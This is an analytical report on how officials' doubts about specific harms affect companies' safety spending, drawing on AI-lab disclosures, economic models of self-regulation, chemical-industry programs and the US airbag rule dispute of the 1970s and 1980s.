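# How official skepticism toward specific AI harms shapes industry safety investment

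## What counts as official skepticism, and what counts as safety investment?

Regulators and political leaders sometimes say that a danger is unproven or exaggerated, and a company that already spends money to guard against it must decide whether to continue. In 1982, for example, US health officials shelved a warning label for aspirin, saying that its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal childhood illness, needed more study. Each aspirin maker then had to choose whether to print a warning anyway. Carmakers, online platforms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have since faced similar choices.

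In this report, official skepticism means a public position by a regulator or government leader that a particular harm is unproven, exaggerated or not worth acting on. We call a harm "doubted" if the officials in power play it down, and "accepted" if they say it is real and needs action. Because these labels describe officials' positions, an election can quickly turn an accepted harm into a doubted one even if the evidence hasn't changed.

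Skepticism comes in several strengths, from weak to strong:

1. A statement of doubt. An official calls the harm overblown in a speech or an interview, and no rule changes.
2. A refusal to act. Someone asks for a rule or a warning, and the agency turns the request down because the evidence of harm does not persuade it.
3. Withdrawal of a rule. The agency takes back a requirement, or a proposal for one, on the same ground.
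4. An end to measurement or guidance. The agency stops collecting data on the harm, or strikes it from the advice it gives to companies. After that it becomes harder for anyone to find out whether the doubt was justified.
5. Hostility to those who work on the harm. Officials investigate, defund or publicly accuse researchers, or a company's own safety staff.

### Cost, remedy and silence

An official can oppose a safety rule without doubting the harm. Some accept the estimate of deaths or injuries but think the rule costs more than it would save. A cheaper safeguard could win them over, but probably not a skeptic, who sees little harm to prevent. Others object to the remedy. A minister may believe that false stories mislead voters and still hold, on free-speech grounds, that government should not press platforms to remove them. Much apparent skepticism is inaction. Agencies have limited staff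 and never take up most hazards, so a company can't tell from their silence what they believe.

A recent American case shows how easily these can be mixed. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its 2009 "endangerment finding", the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health, and with it all federal greenhouse gas limits on vehicles. When the agency proposed the repeal, it cited an Energy Department report arguing that the dangers of climate change were overstated. *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026) reports that the final rule omitted those citations. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives two grounds: the Clean Air Act does not authorize such standards, and vehicle standards are futile because they cannot materially affect the climate. It also claims savings of more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle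 costs. These are arguments about law, remedy and cost. *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, reports that the agency explicitly said its decision does not rest on climate science. Yet President Trump called climate change "a giant scam" when he announced the repeal, according to *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026).

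The president expressed skepticism in speech, but the written position did not, so it is fair to count the remark as a statement of doubt and the repeal as a withdrawal on other grounds. The repeal also ended carmakers' duty to measure and report these emissions, so measurement can stop without any formal finding of doubt. Officials may not have been doing what companies wanted, since the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief* describes the repeal as "largely unwanted by industry".

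The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* is harder to classify. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. Removing a harm from official guidance is a fairly strong form of skepticism. But the stated reason was that government policy should not interfere with free speech, which is an objection to a remedy, not a claim that misinformation is harmless. Cases like this need separate entries for what officials did and the reason they gave.

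Official skepticism, as defined here, can be correct. Sometimes the evidence for a harm is thin, and later research clears the product. Studying only cases in which the danger proved real would make every company that cut a safeguard look reckless and every company that kept one look wise, simply because of the selection. If the harm was not real, a company that kept its safeguard wasted money that it could perhaps have spent on preventing a real one. Later findings also don't settle whether a doubt was reasonable at the time, since it may have fit the available studies even if it looks foolish now, or turned out right by luck. Judging a company's response therefore requires assessing the evidence both as it stood in the year of the decision and as it stood later.

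### The trouble with measuring safety investment

A safeguard is a product feature, test, warning, team or procedure meant to reduce a particular harm. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and testing time a company devotes to its safeguards, plus the sales it forgoes because of them. A company forgoes sales when it delays a launch for another month of tests or turns away customers whose use appears dangerous, but these losses don't appear in its budget.

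Most companies do not publish their safety budgets. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down spending at the AI developers Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into computing power for research, other computing power, staff and everything else. The breakdown has no category for safety, and the group could not separate out even staff costs for Anthropic.

Anthropic has since estimated, in September 2026, that safety work took about 6% of the computing power ("compute") it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers one week at one company, and only research compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates that paying customers account for at most 27 to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending, and safety's share is smaller when that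 spending is included in the total. However, the figure may understate the effort put into safety. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) says Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. For example, employing twenty people to read test transcripts costs a lot in salaries but uses very little compute.

Without budgets, outsiders fall back on what they can see, which mostly means staff numbers, product features, test reports and written commitments.

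Companies seldom disclose how many people work on safety. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI developers, the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical staff worked in each company's safety research teams. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that handles immediate product safety such as filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving their size. Even an accurate count is an incomplete measure of safety investment. A company can close a safety team and move its members to product groups, where they may continue the same work or drop it. It can also keep the team but make it ineffective by denying it compute or the authority to delay a launch.

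Product features are better evidence in one respect, because anyone can check for them, as with an airbag in a car. But a feature shows only that a safeguard exists, not how much the company spends to keep it effective. A content filter can keep running for years after the people who updated it have left. Some safeguards aren't visible to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could not assess what companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

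Test reports depend on what a company chooses to test and publish. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that its published summary did not mention them. Often there is no report at all. Researchers who compiled an index of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields. The gaps clustered in the categories for safety and for how agents interact with their surroundings, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Only four agents had their own system card (a developer's account of a system and its tests). A company that publishes no report may still have run tests and kept the results private.

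Written commitments are the easiest evidence to find and probably the weakest. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to that date, spread over four years, to the problem of keeping AI far smarter than people under control (cited by Gan). If a company's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's stock is only a fortieth of the stock three years from now. Pledges of money may also cover more than safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation among recent funding for "resilience", society's ability to withstand harm from AI. OpenAI's survey answer to the Future of Life Institute shows that the $25 billion also covers curing disease, and that the foundation had promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. A published safety policy may not be in force yet. Asked how far they had carried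 out their frameworks, Google DeepMind answered "fully" and OpenAI answered that the work was in progress, but outsiders can't check either reply.

Other studies measure safety investment by the share of a company's publications that deal with safety, or by expert grades such as those in the AI Safety Index. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the publication share but concedes at the outset that its connection to what it is meant to capture is dubious. The institute that publishes the index admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing poor practice from poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share that concern. The grades are useful for comparing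 what companies disclose but much less useful for estimating what they spend.

Even if a company opened its books, someone would still have to decide which work counts as safety. Training a chatbot to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it less likely to do harm but also makes it a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and worry that companies would relabel their work to their advantage. They suggest erring toward classifying doubtful activities as capabilities work, meaning work that makes models more powerful.

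Better figures may be coming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) includes researcher headcount and compute distribution in its list of measures that companies could track fairly easily. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to report regularly on how they use their compute and third-party auditors to verify the reports. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. None of this will recover figures for past years, though, and a study of how companies reacted to a change of government needs figures from before and after the change.

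### Four responses and three comparisons

When officials start to doubt a harm, a company with a safeguard against it can cut the safeguard or keep it at its current level. It can also turn to self-regulation, in which a company or industry sets and polices its own rules, often through voluntary commitments (public promises about safety that carry no legal penalty of their own if broken). Or it can move the resources to another harm, perhaps one that the same officials accept. Companies combine these responses, and a firm may cut a team and sign an industry code in the same month. Some responses are easy to misread. If a company keeps a safeguard but stops talking about it, anyone who counts public statements will think it made a cut. If it moves resources to another harm, people who track only the first harm will see a cut even though the total hasn't changed.

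The simplest way to look for an effect is to compare a company before and after the officials spoke. But other changes could also explain any difference, such as falling sales, cheaper technology, a court ruling or a new chief executive.

Comparing doubted with accepted harms inside one company partly separates the effect of official skepticism from that of a bad year, which tends to affect work on both. Suppose a company has 100 people working on each harm, and layoffs leave 60 on the doubted one and 70 on the accepted one. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 40 jobs lost on the doubted harm to official skepticism, but the other team's losses suggest that 30 would probably have gone anyway, leaving 10. The comparison between teams can also overstate the effect when staff move from one to the other. If the company lays off nobody and moves 10 people from the doubted harm to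 the accepted one, the teams have 90 and 110 people, and the gap of 20 is twice the number who moved. The two harms may also differ in ways unrelated to officials. If the evidence for the doubted harm was weaker from the start, the company's own scientists may have wanted to cut that work whatever the government thought.

Companies under different governments can also be compared, because one government may doubt a harm that another accepts. But large companies often build one product for many countries, so a strict government can shape what customers get in a lenient one. A company's nationality is also a poor guide to its safety rating. In the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute attributes Z.ai's rating largely to China's regulatory environment rather than the company's own leadership on safety. Yet Mistral, the top AI company in the European Union, came last of the nine companies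 even though the EU is a leader in AI safety regulation. Mistral had not returned the survey, so its low grade may partly reflect missing information.

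## Why would an official's doubt change what a company spends on safety?

Officials who call a danger exaggerated rarely order anyone to drop a safeguard. If a company drops one anyway, it's probably because going without it now looks cheaper.

A company that goes without a safeguard may later face a rule that forces it to catch up in a hurry. People whom the product hurts may sue, and some customers may leave. In the simplest model the company adds up these expected losses and keeps the safeguard if they exceed its cost:

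C < (p × R) + (q × D) + L

Here C is the cost of the safeguard, p is the chance of a rule, and R is what that rule would cost a company that had gone without the safeguard. q is the chance of lawsuits, D is the damages, and L is the profit lost when customers leave. Together, p and R make up the regulatory threat, which is a company's estimate of how likely binding rules are and how much they would cost it.

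Suppose the safeguard costs $10 million a year, and official doubt cuts the chance of a rule from 30% to 5%. In the last row of the table, lawsuits also become more likely.

| | Rule | Lawsuits | Lost customers | Cost of going without | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the doubt | 0.30 × $20m = $6m | 0.10 × $30m = $3m | $2m | $11m | Keep |
| After the doubt | 0.05 × $20m = $1m | 0.10 × $30m = $3m | $2m | $6m | Cut |
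| After the doubt, lawsuits likelier | 0.05 × $20m = $1m | 0.25 × $30m = $7.5m | $2m | $10.5m | Keep |

With the original risk of lawsuits, the company keeps the safeguard as long as it thinks the chance of a rule is above 25%. A fall from 90% to 30% would therefore change nothing, but a fall from 30% to 20% would lead it to drop the safeguard. Official doubt can remove only safeguards that cost between $6 million and $11 million. On these figures, the company would keep a $5 million safeguard despite the doubt, and a $12 million one was never worth buying. A study of only cheap safeguards, such as printed warnings, could therefore easily miss the effect of official doubt.

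Real companies don't know these probabilities, and many never write down estimates. They can also scale back a safeguard instead of keeping it in full or dropping it entirely. The model also leaves out that some managers will pay for a safeguard at a loss because they think it's right.

Much of the damage from a company's carelessness also falls on its competitors. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the industry as a whole often bears the cost of a failure to self-regulate. If a scandal would cost an industry $100 million and a company expects to bear a tenth of that, the company counts only $10 million when deciding what to spend on safety.

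### How doubt reaches the budget

Customers may believe the official. If a health agency says a product is fine, fewer people will stop buying it, and L falls. L may have been small to begin with. The political economist Neil Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), notes some evidence that consumers watch prices and care little about corporate responsibility.

An official's doubt also helps companies in court. Under failure-to-warn liability, a company must pay damages if it did not warn users of a danger it knew about or should have known about. If the company can show that the responsible agency was unconvinced of the danger, it has a better argument that it had no reason to know. Membership in an industry safety program can help in a similar way. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) suggests that a chemical company accused of environmental damage could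 cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

Safety staff compete with product teams for money and for time before a launch. While a rule looks likely, they can argue that the company will have to do the safety work anyway. Once officials express doubt, safety staff lose that argument, and their opponents can quote the officials. This could lead to cuts even where no rule was ever close to being adopted, because managers who already disliked a safeguard have a respectable reason to drop it.

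The company's rivals have heard the same official. If they cut the safeguard and lower their prices, the company that keeps it loses sales, which adds to C. Their cuts may also lower the standard of accepted practice that a court would apply. A careful company could win customers from careless ones only if customers can tell them apart. In polls that King and Lenox cite, only people who lived within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry.

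These effects add up. Suppose the chance of a rule falls to 5%, as before, and the doubt also halves both the chance of lawsuits and the loss of customers. The expected cost of going without the safeguard is then $1 million from the rule, $1.5 million from lawsuits and $1 million from lost customers, or $3.5 million in total. The chance of lawsuits would have to rise from 5% to about 27% for a $10 million safeguard to be worth its price.

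### Reasons to keep a safeguard anyway

When an official doubts a harm and the government steps back, a public that already distrusts the industry may grow more nervous, and companies may add safeguards themselves. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that codes emerged only in industries that citizens and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

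Egorov and Harstad (2017) modeled this possibility mathematically in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, with a company that faces both a regulator and activists who can organize a boycott. The company regulates itself to head off public rules when the regulator is active, and to prevent or end a boycott when it isn't. Without an active regulator, the pressure has to come from activists, and a boycott is costly for them to maintain. In the worked example, the expected loss of customers would have to more than triple, from $2 million to over $6 million, to make up for the fall in the chance of a rule. I would expect an increase that large only for products that people can easily do without or replace. Whether the expected loss rises or falls after an official speaks probably depends most on whether customers trust that official.

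Companies may also consider what the next government might do. In the example, cutting the safeguard saves $4 million a year (its $10 million cost less the $6 million expected cost of going without it), or $16 million over a four-year term. Suppose rebuilding it later would cost $40 million because the specialists have left and the suppliers have closed. If the company sees a 50% chance that the next government will bring the threat back, the expected cost of rebuilding is $20 million, so it should keep the safeguard. At 30%, the expected cost is $12 million, so it should cut the safeguard. This reason for keeping a safeguard doesn't apply if engineers can switch it back on in an afternoon.

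Some companies want tighter standards because these would raise their rivals' costs. Innes and Sam (2008) list the hope of spurring such standards among the motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with a wish for fewer inspections. Both motives weaken when officials lose interest, because officials then won't tighten standards and may not send inspectors.

### Self-regulation that forestalls law

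A company can also lower the chance of a rule by spending on safety before regulators act, and economists have worked out when this is profitable.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) builds on the fact that political campaigns take money and effort. Suppose a law would be worth $8 million to consumers and the campaign to win it would cost them $5 million. They would gain $3 million, so they campaign. If the company first adopts safeguards worth slightly more than $3 million to them, the law would add slightly less than $5 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The company can therefore prevent the campaign with safeguards worth less than half as much to consumers as the law.

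If officials doubt the harm and the campaign has only an even chance of success, the law's expected value to consumers is $4 million. That is less than the campaign would cost, so they won't campaign whatever the company does, and the company does best by offering no safeguards. If campaigning were almost free, the company would have to offer consumers nearly everything in the law to stop them from campaigning, so it would gain little by acting before the law passed. Companies therefore benefit most from heading off a law with voluntary safeguards when the threat of one is moderate. If a very strong threat weakens a little, they may even do more voluntarily.

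The theory assumes that the company cannot easily undo a safeguard. Otherwise, the company could wait for the campaign to disband and then remove it. Pollution equipment roughly fits this assumption because the money is already spent, but a safety team or a software filter does not.

To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. The stand-in is imperfect because places with many conservationists also have more customers and neighbors who object to pollution, and companies may have feared their objections as much as regulation.

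Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, instead imagine a regulator and a polluter bargaining over a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. A company that sees a 30% chance of a law costing $20 million will accept an agreement that costs up to $6 million. At 5% it will accept only $1 million. With a single company, Segerson and Miceli show that some agreement always benefits both sides, partly because a voluntary approach leaves the company free to find the cheapest method. But a greater chance of legislation generally produces an agreement with more pollution control. If the chance is large enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but is not guaranteed to.

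Agreement is harder when an industry has more companies, because each would like the others to pay for avoiding regulation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, consider an industry that must meet a collective emissions target or face a tax. They find that a subgroup of firms still has reason to take part even though the rest free-ride. But partial participation may not satisfy real audiences. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments in which voters, environmental activists and government officials read about voluntary programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If that holds outside experiments, one large company's exit could remove much of a program's political value to the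 companies that stay.

The theories similarly predict that as the threat of regulation fades, companies will offer less in new agreements and have less reason to honor old ones, since most voluntary agreements aren't legally binding. The evidence on pollution mostly fits these predictions. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a Boston College research brief, reports that voluntary commitments did little to reduce emissions while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's literature review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018), cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat.

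However, officials in these theories agree that pollution does harm, and the threat varies for other reasons. Applying the results to a harm that officials doubt assumes that companies react the same way when the threat fades because officials no longer believe in the danger. It also assumes that companies will abandon what they built under a strong threat once that threat fades. But a factory that has already paid for a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases, may well leave it on, because switching it off saves only the running costs.

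### Does self-regulation change what companies do?

Even under threat of regulation, a company can sign an industry code and do little to follow it. The best-studied example comes from the chemical industry.

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care, a program all its members had to adopt. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote about the program, the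 association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions data that US law requires plants to report. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The program had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because these firms were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

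Big, well-known companies joined most readily, as one would expect of firms with reputations to protect, and so did companies that polluted more than others in their line of business. Once in the program, members cleaned up no faster than before. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by only about 2. Members' performance also worsened relative to comparable plants, but only by about a ninth of the usual year-to-year variation.

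I read the study as good evidence against a large benefit to Responsible Care's members and weak evidence that the program made them worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, to remove lasting differences between firms, members no longer fell behind by a statistically significant amount. That check has little power, because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The difference between how members and nonmembers changed after 1990 did remain significant under the same check. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, and King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by turning public attention toward the companies outside it.

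Later studies tried harder to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count this study, like King and Lenox's, among those that found voluntary programs counterproductive, though they note that other economists are equally convinced such programs work. Voluntary programs may do better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care improved safety. A plausible reason is that an explosion can wreck the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on strangers.

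Nuclear power had a tougher system. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. It twice passed its assessments to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and described the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The regulator doesn't fully explain that success, because there were also fewer companies to coordinate and they competed less. But the case suggests that if officials stop believing in a danger, an industry's self-policing body has nobody to report a bad member to.

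*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines whether US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

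Their result complicates the theory of forestalling. The threat of regulation may produce many promises but few that companies mean to keep, while routine inspection does more to make them honor what they have signed. If so, an agency that ends inspections or stops collecting data could weaken existing commitments more than one that only withdraws a proposed rule.

Independent checks can supply some of the missing surveillance. In an article for Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government rules, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to verify compliance. In 2005, Responsible Care made independent certification mandatory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

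### What the cases should show

If the cost model is roughly right, companies should respond to official doubt in ways that outsiders can observe:

1. Within the same company, safeguards against doubted harms shrink more than those against accepted harms.
2. Doubt has the most effect where a rule had looked fairly likely and no longer does. If companies make cuts after a mere speech about a harm that no agency was about to regulate, the reason probably lies with customers, courts or internal politics.
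3. Staff and testing, which cost money every year, go before equipment that the company has already paid for. Very cheap safeguards stay.
4. Where lawsuits or state laws still make it expensive to go without a safeguard, companies keep it whatever national officials say.
5. Companies that expect a change of government soon hold on to safeguards that would be slow to rebuild.
6. Once a large company cuts, its rivals follow, especially if customers can't tell whose product is safer.
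7. Voluntary codes appear when the threat of law rises and wither when it fades, a pattern that the online privacy programs of 1997 to 2008 can test. If companies write codes mainly to keep public trust, new ones should instead appear after officials step back.
8. Codes without outside checks change little even while the threat lasts.

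## What did carmakers do when regulators doubted airbags and stronger bumpers?

US regulators spent about twenty years deciding whether to make carmakers protect people who don't wear seat belts. They adopted a requirement, postponed it, suspended it, revived it, cancelled it and revived it again. Carmakers' plans over those years show how companies treat an expensive safeguard when the likelihood of a requirement keeps changing.

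In 1967 the Department of Transportation issued Standard 208, which required seat belts in all new cars. Few people wore them, so the department turned to "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant. One kind is the airbag, and another is the automatic seat belt, which is attached to the door and wraps around the occupant as the door closes. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. Justice White (1983) cites that estimate in the Supreme Court's opinion on the cancelled passive restraint rule, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*.

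The officials who cancelled the requirement doubted that it would improve safety enough to justify its cost. They did not deny that crashes kill unbelted people or that airbags save them. The episode is therefore better evidence of what companies do when a rule becomes less likely than of what they do when officials doubt a harm.

### Nixon's delay and General Motors' air cushion

On April 27, 1971, Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford went to the Oval Office to complain about safety rules, including one that would soon require passive restraints. According to the transcript in PBS's *Rollover*, President Nixon conceded that there may be safety problems and, after an unintelligible gap, added, "I think they're greatly exaggerated, but there are some." Iacocca told him that airbags would add $250 to the cost of a car, five times the regulators' figure. He also said that Ford could not find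 an employee willing to drive a test car with a live airbag.

Nixon promised only to look into it, but his aide John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to stop the airbag regulations, according to Albaum's *Safety Sells* (2005). Albaum's history is the fullest account of the dispute, but it isn't neutral, because he sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund and that campaigned for airbags. PBS's *Conversation with Sec. Volpe* records that Transportation Secretary John Volpe fought the order and warned Ehrlichman of an "avalanche" of protest in the newspapers. Volpe lost, and in October 1971 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from August 1973 to August 1975. It adopted the change the following February.

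The public saw only a delay, but Ford's leaders had heard the president's opinion in person and could use it to reassess the threat of regulation.

General Motors (GM) was more receptive to airbags. *GM and air bag decade delay*, a critical account of the company's conduct, says GM promised in 1970 to make them available on all its cars by the 1975 model year. From 1974 to 1976 it offered them only as an option on some larger models. Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt* reports that GM expected to sell 100,000 of these cars but built about 10,000. By 1975 GM said it had spent $60 million on the system and was losing $250 on each one it sold.

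When GM surveyed 475 buyers of full-size Oldsmobiles, nearly a third had never heard of the airbag option and 3% had bought it. About a third said they would be very interested at $100, but only 1% at $300. The oil crisis had also ruined sales of large cars, the only ones on which GM offered airbags. The poor sales were therefore weaker evidence of low demand for airbags in general than GM claimed, although they do suggest that few customers would have left a company for not having them. GM stopped selling airbags after the 1976 model year, when it had no firm deadline to meet.

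### A rule returns, and the airbags disappear anyway

While they waited for passive restraints, carmakers could comply by installing an "ignition interlock", which kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. In the insurance institute's survey, 44% of drivers with an interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of those whose cars had only a buzzer and a light. But drivers hated the interlock, and in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring it.

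The backlash made later officials cautious. Transportation Secretary William Coleman found the technology feasible but suspended the passive restraint requirement in December 1976 because he expected the public to resist. He proposed a demonstration of up to 500,000 cars instead, and several carmakers signed agreements to take part. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the demonstration unnecessary and in 1977 issued a rule requiring passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984.

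Adams asked the companies to continue their voluntary plans in the meantime. Henry Ford II refused, because the department had already decided the issue. GM said it would still offer airbags on all its large cars and was willing to discuss continuing even if Congress struck down the rule.

In 1977 NHTSA expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981 they planned belts for 99%. Albaum's chronology shows that much of this change came before any official reversal:

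- In September 1979 GM withdrew airbags from its plans for the next models, because tests had shown a danger to children sitting or standing too close to the dashboard. By December it said it had the problem under control.
- In June 1980 GM cancelled all airbags for its 1982 models to save $20 million in investment during a sales slump. The rule was still in force, and Ronald Reagan's election was five months away.
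- In February 1981 Ford cancelled its plans for airbags on large Lincolns. It blamed the shrinking market for large cars, rising costs and low expected sales, among other things. In the same month the new administration proposed delaying the rule.

Ford's timing is consistent with official doubt having had an effect, but GM's isn't. Both companies had found a cheaper way to comply, though their customers didn't necessarily prefer it. In a 1979 GM study, 70% of 195 owners chose a $360 airbag over automatic belts costing $80 to $150. Albaum suspects GM feared that people might sue over airbag injuries and that the price would hurt sales. If so, fear of liability discouraged investment in a safeguard instead of protecting it. The cost model described earlier counts only the lawsuits a company risks by going without a safeguard. It would have to subtract those the safeguard may cause.

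### Why NHTSA withdrew the rule, and what the Supreme Court replied

The Reagan administration took office promising to deregulate the car industry. In February 1981 the Transportation Department proposed delaying the requirement for large cars by one year, and conceded that this would lead to 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. It adopted the delay in April, after revising its estimate of additional deaths to between 75 and 490. That October, NHTSA's new administrator, Raymond Peck, withdrew the requirement entirely.

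Peck based his reasoning on the carmakers' own plans. Nearly all cars would have automatic belts, and in most of them the owner could easily detach the belt and leave it off. Once detached, it would be no better than an ordinary belt that nobody fastened. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point rise in belt use, while the rule would cost about $1 billion. It also feared that an expensive failure would turn people against safety rules in general. GM and Chrysler had made much the same argument when they commented on the proposed delay. But the companies had chosen this weak way of complying, and the government released them from the rule because it was weak. Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter, raised this objection at a congressional hearing before Peck decided.

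The agency had some evidence on how people used automatic belts. Volkswagen had sold about 350,000 Rabbits with them, and GM about 21,000 Chevettes:

| Car | Drivers using ordinary belts | Drivers using automatic belts | Interlock on the automatic belt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | 34% | 84% | Yes |
| Chevette, 1978–79 | 34% | 72% | Yes |
| Chevette, 1980 | 31% | 70% | No |

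NHTSA discounted these figures because buyers had chosen the cars voluntarily and because most of the belts came with an interlock, which Congress no longer let the agency require. The first objection is a good one, but the second looks weaker because owners of 1980 Chevettes used their belts about as often without the interlock. Even a much smaller increase in belt use might have been enough, since the appeals court put the rule's break-even point at 13 percentage points.

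Insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Justice White reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have stopped accepting them, and that nothing in its findings cast doubt on airbags. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. An automatic belt keeps working until somebody disconnects it, so drivers who forget to fasten an ordinary belt on each trip would probably use it more.

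The Court sent the rule back to NHTSA without ordering the agency to reinstate it, and told the agency to justify whatever it did next. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four justices who found the agency's case on detachable belts adequate, called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising a rule. Under both opinions, a new administration can be more skeptical than the last, as long as it stays within the law and explains itself. For companies, this meant a withdrawn rule could come back even without another election.

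### What each company did in the gap

No passive restraint rule was in effect from October 1981 to July 1984. Albaum's account lets readers compare four companies before, during and after that period.

| Company | Before the withdrawal | October 1981 to July 1984 | After the 1984 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Cancelled airbags for 1982 models | Did not take up NHTSA's request to offer them voluntarily | Announced driver airbags as an option on some 1988 models |
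| Ford | Cancelled airbags on large Lincolns | Agreed to build a government fleet with driver airbags | Sold them as an option from 1986, and as standard on some models from 1989 |
| Chrysler | Had planned them as an option on two 1981 models | Did not take up NHTSA's request | Announced them as standard equipment in May 1988 |
| Mercedes-Benz | Planned them for all 1982 cars sold in the US | Postponed, then announced in January 1983 that it would offer them | Made driver airbags standard on all models by 1986 |

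The clearest sign that official doubt delayed an airbag comes from Mercedes-Benz. The company had already delivered more than 1,100 cars with airbags in Europe and was preparing to offer them in America. In March 1981 it told NHTSA that the proposed delay had caught it halfway through those preparations and that it was reconsidering its plans. It put off further commitments until Raymond Peck, NHTSA's administrator, had decided.

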